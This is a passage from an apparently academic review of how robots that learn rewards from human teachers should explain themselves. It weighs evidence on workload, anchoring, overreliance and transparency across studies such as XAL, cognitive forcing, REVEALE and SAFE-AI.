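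The workload ratings may also partly reflect the ranking exercise, which people did before filling in the NASA-TLX. Ranking takes little thought when the map has one region, because all the squares tie, and much more when it has eight. The questionnaire asked how demanding it was to understand the values of the squares, but people who had just ranked 25 squares may not have separated understanding the values from ranking them. A teacher who looks at a map and then goes back to guiding the arm would not do any ranking.

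More complex explanations probably raise workload on average in tasks like these, but complexity is a poor predictor of how hard a particular person will find a particular explanation.

### What bits leave out

Research in fields other than explanation supports the idea that mental effort grows with information. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) explains that a person who acts the same way in every situation needs no information about the situation, and that the more finely people adapt their actions to the situation, the more information they have to process. Some cognitive scientists measure the complexity of behaviour by the mutual information between situations and actions. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this measure as a reason to link complexity with response times.

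But two groupings with the same number of bits can differ a lot in difficulty, as Molinaro and Collins (2025) show in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*. Students learned by trial and error which key to press for each of six pictures. Their feedback was geometric figures instead of points. Four of the figures meant success and four meant failure. In some rounds, a single property separated the two sets. For example, all the successful figures might be filled in. In others, students had to consider shape, colour and filling together.

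Both rules split eight figures into two sets of four, which is 1 bit each, but the 51 students in the analysis learned the keys significantly better with the simple rule (p = .002). Molinaro and Collins think people can compress such a rule and store it in long-term memory, which leaves more working memory for learning. They measured learning, not reported workload, but the result suggests people find a grouping easier when they can put it into a few words.

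Workload correlated more strongly with complexity in the random grid (0.53) than in the distance grid (0.23). This could be because the regions of the distance grid formed bands, which people could summarise as "closer is better", while those of the random grid were scattered. With so few participants, the difference could also be due to chance.

Explanations can also contain details that add work but no information. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from explained examples. The full explanation listed every attribute in the rule. Other versions clustered attributes that led to the same result (such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat), removed attributes that made no difference, or did both. The paper lists 99 people in the analysis, but its four groups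 add up to 97.

People classified new examples more accurately if the explanations they had seen used clusters (p = .009 for clusters alone, compared with full explanations). They answered faster only if the explanations used both clusters and removal. Saribatur and colleagues attribute the speed to removal, and the best evidence is that people who saw both methods were faster than people who saw only clusters (p = .017). Removal alone had no significant effect on speed, perhaps because that group had only 15 people.

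One removable detail in their illustration is that a flower has spiky leaves, which every flower in the set has. This detail carries 0 bits, so removing it leaves complexity unchanged, but people may still spend time reading and remembering it. Word count is no better a measure of effort. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) points out that short messages can be obscure and longer ones less cumbersome.

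The calculation also leaves out timing. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people evaluated an AI system best when they got detailed information step by step, which avoided the cognitive load of seeing it all at once. The total number of bits would be the same either way. The benefit appeared only when there was enough detail to be worth dividing up.

More information may even reduce workload at first. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people worked on optimisation problems with and without explanations in the form of rules, pictures or text. Average ratings of mental demand fell from 64–66 out of 100 in the baseline phase to 57–60 with explanations (p < .001), though practice may account for some of the drop. People without an explanation still had to solve the problem, whereas people in the grid experiment who had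 a map of one region had nothing to work out and could only guess. For a teacher with a real task, workload might therefore fall as an explanation becomes informative and rise again when it becomes too detailed. Sanneman and colleagues fitted straight lines, which cannot show such a pattern.

### Setting a workload budget

Sanneman and colleagues propose using their results to design explanations. The designer decides how much workload is acceptable, works out how much complexity that allows, and chooses the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity.

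Suppose a designer wants to explain the distance grid and limits the total workload score to 130. On the fitted line for the grids, that score corresponds to (130 − 79.8) / 33.5, or about 1.5 bits. The designer could then divide the squares into three bands: up to one step from the best square, two or three steps, and four or more. These bands have a complexity of about 1.5 bits and a distortion of 0.03, compared with a distortion of 0.23 for a single region. Showing every reward exactly would take seven bands and 2.5 bits, with a predicted workload score of about 165.

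By the same calculation, somebody whose baseline is 15 points higher has room for only about 1 bit, or two bands. In the colour task, the average baseline of 156 already exceeds the limit, so the recipe would allow no information. A designer would have to measure the baseline for each new task, and preferably for each person. The mixed model also assumes that an extra bit adds the same workload for everyone, which is unlikely to hold for a teacher whose situation keeps changing. In a study of people and robots, *Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (2025) found that more complex ways of guiding people through a task tended to increase mental processing demands, but could improve understanding when people had to shift their attention and revise their expectations.

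Choosing the limit is also difficult. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that there is no universal workload score above which a person is overloaded. Designers can compare the workload of two explanations more easily than they can justify a fixed maximum. For someone teaching a robot, a better limit might be the point at which their feedback starts to get worse, but finding it would require an experiment that measures the feedback.

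Kuo and colleagues tested a way to forecast workload before people do a task. They had AI agents based on language models draft emails, use websites and converse with another agent, and then predict NASA-TLX scores. They compared these predictions with ratings from 162 people who did the same tasks. The predictions were closest when the agent had a description of a person to imitate and carried out the task. However, agents and people differed in which sources of workload affected their scores. These sources included both the task's own difficulty and burdens added to it. Designers of explanations need to tell these two apart, because only the added burden can be removed without losing content. The study didn't include explanations of rewards.

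Some combinations of low workload and high accuracy are impossible, whatever explanation the designer chooses. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation with an error below a given level needs a minimum number of bits. If that minimum exceeds the budget, the designer has to accept a larger error or give the person more time. The theorem measures an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and holds only up to an unknown constant, so designers can't use it to calculate a figure for a heat map.

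The recipe also requires knowing the reward of every situation. Sanneman and colleagues assume that the designer knows the true reward, and expect more distortion when the designer doesn't. A robot explaining its own current reward can look up the weights, but while it is still learning it has many possible sets of weights, and the recipe doesn't specify which to explain. If the robot wrongly gives the laptop almost no weight, even the explanation with the least distortion will put the space around the laptop in the same region as an empty part of the table. A teacher shown this on a map of the table can object if they think to look there.

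Another obstacle is that the exact method slows down considerably as the number of situations grows. The experiments covered 25 squares and 122 colours, but dividing each of the mug robot's four features into just ten levels gives 10,000 combinations. Sanneman and colleagues expect faster approximate methods to help, but they didn't test them on explanations. They also didn't ask participants to teach a robot, so the link between a well-chosen budget and better feedback remains untested.

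Finally, distortion is an average, so rare dangers barely affect it. Suppose 99 positions of the mug are worth +1 and one, right beside the person's elbow, is worth −1. Putting all 100 in a single region leaves a distortion of only 0.04, but the map no longer shows the position the teacher most needs to know about. Showing that position separately would add less than a tenth of a bit. A designer who stops adding detail once the average error looks small would leave that position out. Giving dangerous situations extra weight in the average could prevent this.

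## When explanations bias the person giving feedback

Seeing a robot's weights can help a teacher find a mistake, but it can also lead them to accept it. Suppose the mug robot reports a weight of 3 for distance from the person and 0.5 for distance from the laptop, then asks whether that sounds right. If it had asked for the teacher's view first, they would have said that the two matter equally. Now they start from 0.5, and people tend to stay too close to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. To check whether 0.5 is too low, the teacher would have to picture the mug's path past the laptop in several layouts, while saying yes takes a second. The robot then counts the approval as more evidence for the weights it reported, which increases its confidence in them even though they are wrong.

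An automatic yes is weak evidence, as it is from people who accept a robot's advice because they trust it, but here the explanation itself can produce the yes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the robot's weights are right, and that a teacher who judges for themselves approves right weights 90% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. If the explanation sways the teacher into approving whatever they see 60% of the time, three approvals should leave the robot at most 74% sure of its weights. A robot that takes them as independent judgments will be 99% sure. (ASQ avoids the problem, because its robot names a feature it is unsure about and doesn't state a weight for the teacher to adopt.)

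Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured something close to this whole chain, though with language models rather than robots. They had 410 people tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some people worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by a language model. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. People adopted many of the suggestions. The same model then scored significantly higher against tags from people who had seen its suggestions than against tags from people who had worked alone.

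Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because people who saw suggestions did no worse on comprehension questions about the task and worked no faster. The themes are open to interpretation, so some suggestions may have reminded people of tags they would have endorsed anyway. But a learner can't distinguish a useful reminder from undue influence using the approvals alone.

### Teaching a classifier that explains itself

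In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied this danger in people teaching a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The classifier used census data, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants answered questions about the cases where its predictions were least certain, and it updated after every answer.

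The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw only a person's profile and judged the income themselves. The second also saw the classifier's prediction and said whether it was correct. The third did the same as the second, but also saw a bar chart of the five features that had most influenced the prediction, and rated this explanation. Everyone first practised on 20 cases with the right answers revealed. They then gave 20 answers to each of two classifiers, an early one that had seen two examples and a late one that had learned from 200 more. The analysis covered 36 people, 12 in each group.

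| | No prediction | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the early classifier | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Answers that matched the late classifier | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct answers, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Workload, early (1 to 5) | 2.08 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| Workload, late (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3.14 |

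Explanations had opposite effects on people who knew the task well and people who didn't, which the averages don't show. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing an explanation made people who had done well in practice more accurate and the others less accurate (p = .03). Those who had done less well also wrongly agreed with the classifier more often when they saw an explanation (p = .05). Ghai and colleagues had expected explanations to help these people most. However, each condition had only 12 people, so the comparison is based on about six from each group per condition.

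Anchoring did not measurably harm what the classifier learned, but it had little chance to, because the 200 answers used to train the late classifier came from the census records and not from participants. Any mistakes that participants passed back to the early classifier therefore couldn't build up.

Explanations did help people calibrate their trust. People who saw them trusted the early classifier less than other participants did, and their trust rose more for the late one (p = .03). Showing predictions alone had no such effect. The explanations therefore gave people a better idea of how good the classifier was overall, but misled some of them about individual cases. They increased workload significantly only for people who already knew something about AI, perhaps because those people examined the charts more carefully. Explanations also made the task less satisfying for people low in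 need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

People who saw explanations volunteered richer feedback than people who saw only predictions, who mostly commented on the person's job. Participants who saw explanations left 258 comments, 142 of them specific enough to use. In most of these (81), participants asked for a feature to count more or less, as in "Too much weight put into being married". In another 28, they wanted to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. A robot with a linear reward could use such comments directly, since they are about the reward's weights.

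Participants also rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones (p < .01). But when they agreed with the classifier, their ratings didn't distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. A robot therefore couldn't rely on the ratings to identify which approvals were due to anchoring.

How far this applies to robots depends on what the teacher knows. A person teaching a robot is the authority on what they want, which could protect them as task knowledge protected the stronger judges. But someone who would hate to see coffee on the laptop may still be a novice at deciding how heavily the robot should weight avoiding that, with no idea whether the number should be 0.5 or 3. It would also be harder to notice that they had been swayed, because there is no record of a person's preferences to check their answers against, as there is for income in census data.

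Showing people a system's prediction doesn't always make their answers worse. Ghai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people labelled data more accurately when they saw the prediction.

### Thinking first or checking cheaply

Researchers call it overreliance when people agree with a machine that is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Two much-cited experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether explanations are enough to reduce overreliance.

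Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people seldom examine each explanation and form a general impression of whether to follow the AI. They tested cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they decide so that they think before accepting the AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

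In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The table compares the average for these designs with the average for two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
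| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same wrong ingredient as the AI | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing significantly reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient (p = .003), but people still did much worse on these questions than those without any AI. Since people caught more of the AI's errors but their overall accuracy didn't change, they must have followed its correct suggestions slightly less often. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

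The evidence is mixed for the usual summary that people dislike forcing. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, average ratings of how much they would like to use the system were similar with forcing (3.6 out of 5) and without it (3.8), as were ratings of difficulty.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion by highlighting a path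 to that exit, and the path went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance, since people could easily solve them unaided. The result for medium mazes was inconclusive. In large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were harder to follow than a highlighted path, and people who got them relied on wrong suggestions as much as people who got no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

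The two sets of results are compatible. In the meal task, checking the AI meant doing the task itself, which was to work out which ingredient had the most carbohydrates. In a large maze, people could follow a highlighted path much faster than they could find the way out. A list of reward weights is probably more like the written directions, because the teacher has to translate it into movement. A path drawn across the table is closer to the highlighted path, but its errors are harder to see than a line crossing a wall, because only the teacher can decide whether the mug passes too close to the laptop.

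Recent work supports the argument about effort but weakens the case for both remedies. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, as the argument about effort predicts. But bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, unlike in the maze experiment. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught more errors.

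Cognitive forcing doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly for people low in need for cognition. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but it significantly increased the number of correct complete answers only among people high in need for cognition.

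Explanations in words have also worked poorly. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), they didn't make people significantly better at relying on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. Perhaps the sources gave people something to check besides the AI's own account.

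### Approving a robot's reward function

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, propose REVEALE, a method in which approval has a central role. They give the example of a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people walking dogs but contain no examples of a dog on its own. Several reward functions fit these data, including one under which the car would stop for a person with dogs but might hit a lone dog.

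A human tester checks the reward by picking a situation from the data, and the car explains how much each feature contributes to its reward there. It might report 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. A tester who notices the low figure for dogs should reject this explanation. The car then explains another reward function that fits the data, and the tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning. The car updates its beliefs, and the cycle repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

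REVEALE treats an approved explanation as though the tester had written it, and rules out every reward function that would produce a different one. With a linear reward, the explanation can simply be the list of weights, so one approval settles how much each feature counts relative to the rest. If a tester approves an incorrect laptop weight of 0.5 because it sounds plausible, the true reward gets a probability of zero, and no later feedback can raise it. Testing more situations offers little protection, because a linear reward has the same weights everywhere and the tester may just repeat the same judgment. For rewards represented by neural networks, the method uses a softer penalty, so a mistaken approval would bias what the robot learns without ruling out the true reward.

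Mahmud and colleagues assume that all feedback is correct and tested the method in simulation. In the example with the dogs, a car that learned only from ranked trajectories got an average reward of −4.19 in new situations. With feedback on explanations it got −2.01, and the best possible score was −2.00. When the explanations instead showed how strongly each feature affected the reward but not whether the effect was good or bad, the car got −15.6, far worse than with no explanations, even though the feedback was accurate. The tester could confirm that dogs mattered, but the explanation didn't reveal that the car might have the direction wrong. In *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), the same researchers leave guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester to future work.

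A tester's approval is good evidence that an explanation is right if they would probably have rejected a wrong one. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people often failed to reject wrong answers. The AI chose the right ingredient 75% of the time. People who saw its explanation at once agreed with about 72% of its right choices and 64% of its wrong ones, so their agreement raised the chance that it was right only from 75% to about 77%. With forcing, agreement raised it to about 81%. These people were judging unfamiliar facts about food, and teachers may do better at judging their own preferences. But nobody has measured how often people approve wrong reward explanations in REVEALE, and without that figure a robot can't calculate how strongly an approval supports an explanation.

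REVEALE also makes rejecting an explanation more work than approving it, because a tester who rejects one gets another to compare. Going by Beck and colleagues' results, this would encourage people to approve wrong explanations.

### Asking for the person's view first

Ghai and colleagues suggest having people make their own judgment before they see the explanation, but they didn't test this. Buçinca and colleagues tested a similar sequence in one of their three forcing designs, where people answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and decided whether to change their answer. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports this version.

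Asking first also helps a robot that learns from the answers, because an explanation the teacher hasn't seen can't influence their first answer. The robot could give that answer full weight and give less weight to any later change towards its own view. It would still need to show the explanation afterwards, because a teacher who has forgotten the laptop will probably leave it out of their first answer too. Asking twice takes more effort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can raise cognitive load and reduce performance. A robot could limit the extra work by asking first only some of the time. Schroeder and colleagues measured the influence of suggestions by comparing people who saw them with people who didn't, and a robot could use the same comparison to estimate how much its explanations sway its teacher.

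Ghai and colleagues also propose explanations that leave out the machine's conclusion, so that people have nothing to copy. The closest evidence, a study cited in *AI Watchdog*, is discouraging. Partial solutions from an AI reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. People may need to see all of the machine's reasoning to find the flaw in it.

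Evidence is mixed on whether showing the machine's confidence helps. It significantly improved reliance in *Engaging with AI*, but in the meal experiment a message about the AI's uncertainty worked no better than the explanation alone. Showing confidence also can't help when a robot is confident and wrong, as it may be after several automatic approvals.

Making errors easier to spot worked best in the maze experiments, but this may not be enough when people see what others do. In the simulations in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), checking collapsed when people could see others using AI output unchecked. Making checks easier didn't fix this, but making other people's checking visible did. If several people share a robot, it might help to show each of them which explanations the others have questioned, though this could anchor their judgment if they see it before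 giving their own view.

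## Fitting explanations to the person's needs, workload and trust

People who share a robot may need different explanations from it, because they have different decisions to make. Sanneman and Shah's *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* sets out a procedure that starts with those decisions and derives from them what the robot should explain.

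### From decisions to explanations

The designer begins with a goal-directed task analysis, a method from Mica Endsley's work on situation awareness. The designer writes down the person's goals, breaks them into sub-goals and lists the decisions each sub-goal involves. For each decision, the designer notes what the person must perceive, understand and predict, and chooses explanations that provide that information. Researchers test the explanations with SAGAT, Endsley's method of pausing the task to ask the person questions, which they take from these notes.

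Sanneman and Shah give the example of a planetary rover searching for water, with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its experiments. The engineer needs to know how much charge the battery has, how much power the drive to the next site will take, and whether enough will remain for the experiment there, and each of these becomes a test question. A skilled engineer could work out the last answer from the other two, but Sanneman and Shah recommend stating predictions directly when the calculation is too hard or too slow to do on the job. The scientist gets a different list, because unneeded information still takes up attention.

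The table applies the procedure to two people who work with mug-carrying robots.

| | Person correcting one robot | Supervisor of six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Main decision | Whether to push the arm, and which way | Which robot to help first |
| Perceive | Where the mug is and how near it is to the laptop | Which robots have stopped or are waiting for an answer |
| Understand | That the laptop has a weight of 0.5 and the person a weight of 3 | What each waiting robot is unsure about |
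| Predict | The rest of the path, and how a push would change it | Which robots will need help soon, and what they will do if nobody answers |

A path projected onto the table and a sentence about the laptop's weight would cover most of what the first person needs. If all six robots reported their four weights, the supervisor would see 24 numbers, few of which would help in deciding which robot to help first. A list of waiting robots in order of urgency would be more useful. Researchers could test the list by freezing the supervisor's screen, asking which robots are waiting and which will need help next, and checking the answers against the robots' logs.

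The procedure also affects how a robot should answer questions. Someone who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, which psychologists call a foil. A teacher who asks why the mug passed so close to the laptop probably wants to know why the robot didn't take a wider path, so the answer should compare those two paths instead of describing the whole reward function.

Predictions can run forwards or backwards. Forward simulation starts from a change, such as moving the laptop, and gives the robot's new path. Backward reasoning starts from the outcome a person wants and works out what would produce it. In the earlier example, path A scores 4 for distance from the laptop and 3 for distance from the person, and path B scores 2 and 6. With a weight of 3 on the person and θ on the laptop, the robot switches to the wider path A when

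4θ + 9 > 2θ + 18, so when θ > 4.5

A teacher who wants the laptop and the person to count equally needs to teach a laptop weight of only 3, so the path in this layout should not change even after a perfect lesson. If the teacher keeps pushing until the path changes, the robot will learn a laptop weight that is too high. An explanation that gives the weight at which the path changes could prevent this.

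The procedure depends on the designer's list of decisions. If the designer makes it by interviewing teachers who forget to mention the laptop, the laptop will be missing from both the explanations and the test questions. Checking the list against the features in the robot's reward function would catch that omission, but not a feature missing from both. Sanneman and Shah left experiments on SAFE-AI itself to future work. They note that researchers have mostly studied situation awareness in fast-changing settings, so it may be less useful in slower ones.

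### How much to explain, and what to say about reliability

The task analysis determines what people need to know, and their workload limits how much they can take in and when. Sanneman and Shah distinguish local workload, which depends on how much a single explanation contains, from global workload, which depends on how many explanations arrive over a period. If a robot reports one weight after every trip, each message may be short, but the number of messages may still exhaust the person teaching it.

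For local workload, they suggest using George Miller's 1956 rule that people can hold about seven items, plus or minus two, in short-term memory. That limit has to cover everything the person must keep in mind to use the explanation. When there is more useful information than the person can handle, the robot has to rank it by relevance. (The workload-budget recipe addresses the same problem using bits.) They also recommend displays that let people see a relationship instead of calculating it. However, they cite a 2013 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which the completeness of explanations mattered more than their brevity for accuracy and trust.

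To calibrate trust, Sanneman and Shah recommend that a robot give information about three things that Lee and See identified as bases of trust. For the mug robot, this might look as follows:

- Purpose: it can carry a mug past objects on its list, but it cannot detect trailing cables.
- Process: it estimated its distances from ten demonstrations, all with the laptop on the left.
- Performance: it kept the distance its teacher wanted on 18 of its last 20 trips.

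A robot should also report how reliable its explanations are, since a system can do a task well and explain it badly. When a robot is learning objectives, its task performance is the hardest figure to get, because somebody has to tell it which trips were right.

### Novices and experts

Two people with the same decisions to make may need different amounts of explanation. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, using the game Minecraft, where a simulated robot gathered materials and a person built a house. Depending on the condition, the robot described what it was doing in a short phrase, such as "Chop Birch Wood", showed a decision tree of the rules behind its choices, or gave no explanation.

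They first had 48 people watch recordings of the game, which paused every two minutes for questions. Both explanations helped people understand the robot's decisions, but the tree helped more. Compared with no explanation, only the tree significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do next (p < .05). Neither explanation improved their perception of the current situation, probably because they could already see the robot's view on the screen.

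In a second experiment, 30 other people played the game. Paleja and colleagues used separate groups because stopping a task to ask questions can disrupt it. In a teaching experiment, a question about the laptop would also remind the teacher of the laptop. All 30 players had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, but their speeds when building the house alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 13 as novices and 17 as experts.

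Novices finished the house significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation or with the tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without them (p < .05). They were also slower when the robot showed its guess about what they were doing as well as its own plans. The tree gave watchers the best understanding but did not speed up either group of players. Players had to look away from the house to read the tree, while watchers had nothing else to do.

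The researchers divided people into novices and experts after looking at the data, and both groups are small. They had also designed the robot to be highly cooperative, so its behaviour may already have matched what experts expected. An expert whose robot had learned the wrong objective would have more to gain from an explanation. The experts' experience was also with the task rather than with robots, and someone who has carried coffee for years may still need help to understand what a weight of 0.5 implies.

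Players' NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the explanations, even though their building times did.

### An explanation that kept trust steady

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied explanations for a robot's unexpected change of route. In a virtual military mission, 82 people followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, and counted red and blue barrels on the way. A demonstration and a training mission led them to expect a route over a bridge. In the main mission, the robot turned off early towards a riverbed.

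The robot gave half of the participants four short spoken updates per mission. At the turn, it told them it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the other half, it turned without saying anything. Participants then learned either that the shortcut had brought them there two minutes early or that quicksand had blocked it and the mission had failed.

Trust in the silent robot dropped after the turn, while trust in the robot that explained itself stayed steady. The gap was 1.2 points on a seven-point scale just after the turn and 0.8 at the end. During the training mission, when everything went to plan, the updates made no difference to trust. This suggests that the explanation of the turn mattered and not just the voice, although only the robot that explained itself spoke.

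The updates had no significant effect on any part of the NASA-TLX or on how accurately people counted barrels. This doesn't show that the updates added no workload or did no harm to accuracy, but four spoken sentences are a small burden for people whose main task is visual. The participants also had no decision to make about the robot, since they had to follow it wherever it went.

### Why studies disagree about transparency and workload

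In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues conclude instead that transparency raises workload, based on a US Army laboratory study. They had 24 Army aviators do four jobs at once on a computer: respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel tanks. An automated system could take over any of these jobs. The transparent display had an extra panel showing an estimate of the pilot's workload and the thresholds at which the system would step in, while the opaque display showed only the switches.

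The published averages don't fit this conclusion. The table combines the two ways in which the automation could take over a job.

| | Opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rated during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Prediction (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

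Neither workload rating differed significantly between the displays. The other four measures did, and three of them favour the transparent display. According to the report, the researchers reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers always meant a higher workload. They then seem to have interpreted the reversed scores as though higher meant better. The combined test behind the headline result (p = .002) shows that the displays had different effects, but not which one was more demanding. If the table follows the stated scoring rule, pilots multitasked and predicted events better with the extra panel, though they understood the current situation slightly less well. The advice to use opaque displays by default therefore lacks support.

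The study's results are clearer on who decides on a handover. In half of the sessions the system only suggested taking over a task, and in the other half it took over without asking. Pilots who could decide for themselves scored 0.84 on questions about understanding, against 0.64 for forced handovers (p < .001). They also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated (13% against 26%, p = .049). Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of trust, but looking away from an automated task can also be a sign of complacency.

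The evidence conflicts even without this study. Kox and colleagues attribute the conflict to how broadly researchers use the word "transparency" and to differences between tasks. Four spoken sentences, a decision tree and a panel of graphs all count as transparency, but they make different demands on a person's eyes, ears and memory.

The effect of an explanation also depends on what people would otherwise have to work out. A short phrase can save a novice from having to watch the robot, but for an expert who has already guessed the explanation, it is one more thing to read. On a routine trip, an explanation may add a little work without answering any question, but after a surprise it can save a person the work of finding out what went wrong.

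Some of the disagreement probably comes from measurement. People can compensate for extra demands by working more slowly, as the experts in Paleja and colleagues' study may have done, and report the same workload as before. Studies with a few dozen participants can also easily miss a moderate effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" may not contradict one of "higher workload".

### Before or after a failure

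*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations given before a robot failed with those given after. In an online study, 186 people watched videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray. An experimenter interfered by emptying or moving the screw bin, or by putting the tray out of reach.

The reactive robot tried the action, failed and then said which step had gone wrong, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it had not detected one. The proactive robot continuously checked the assumptions behind its plan, such as whether its camera image was up to date. When an assumption failed, it named the problem and said what it would be unable to do as a result. People found the proactive robot more intelligent and trustworthy, and its explanations more understandable and better timed.

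The proactive explanations came earlier and also named a cause, while the reactive robot could report only that it had not detected a screw. People may therefore have preferred the proactive explanations for the better information rather than the earlier warning. They also only watched, so the study doesn't show whether an early explanation would have helped them fix the problem.

An early explanation also helps someone who is teaching a robot. If the arm announces its path before it moves, the teacher can object before the mug reaches the laptop and before the robot interprets their silence as approval. But a robot that checks only for failures would not give this warning, because a path close to the laptop breaks none of its assumptions and its mistaken reward function rates the path as good. To give it, the robot would have to announce its plans even when it expects no trouble. This could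 bias the teacher's judgment, as explanations can when they come before a person has formed a view.

Announcing every plan would also be tiring. Kox and colleagues think their routine updates didn't affect trust during training because the demonstration had already told people what to expect. They call this displacement, a term from earlier work for giving people information before a task so that they don't need it during the task. The mug robot could explain its usual path and weights before the lesson, when the teacher's hands are free, and speak during the lesson only when it is about to do something different. Kox and colleagues also endorse a suggestion from earlier research that a robot should ask permission before it departs from the plan, or agree in advance on when it may do so. Asking permission would give the teacher a chance to correct the new plan before the robot acts on it.

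### Adjusting explanations as people work

If the right amount of explanation varies between people and from minute to minute, a robot could adjust how much it explains. Kox and colleagues point to a 2020 paper by Akash and colleagues, *Human Trust-Based Feedback Control*, as a promising direction. It treats a person's trust and workload as hidden states, estimates in real time how transparency affects them, and varies how much the machine shows. Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, because the machine must choose actions when it can only estimate the state.

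In a made-up example, the only state hidden from the mug robot's controller is whether the teacher is busy or free, and the controller initially gives each a probability of 50%. It then observes how quickly the teacher answers a question. Busy teachers answer slowly 80% of the time and free ones 20% of the time, so by Bayes' rule, one slow answer raises the probability that the teacher is busy from 50% to 80%, while one quick answer lowers it to 20%.

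The robot then chooses between two explanations. Its objective is the chance that the teacher's next correction is right:

| | Teacher is free | Teacher is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of weights | 90% | 50% |
| One sentence | 80% | 70% |

If q is the probability that the teacher is busy, expected accuracy is 90 − 40q per cent with the full list and 80 − 10q per cent with the sentence, so the full list is better only when q is below one third. The robot therefore starts with the sentence. It keeps using it after a slow answer (72% expected accuracy, against 58% for the full list) and switches to the full list after a quick one (82%, against 78% for the sentence). A more complete controller would also plan ahead, since a long explanation now can make the teacher busier a minute later.

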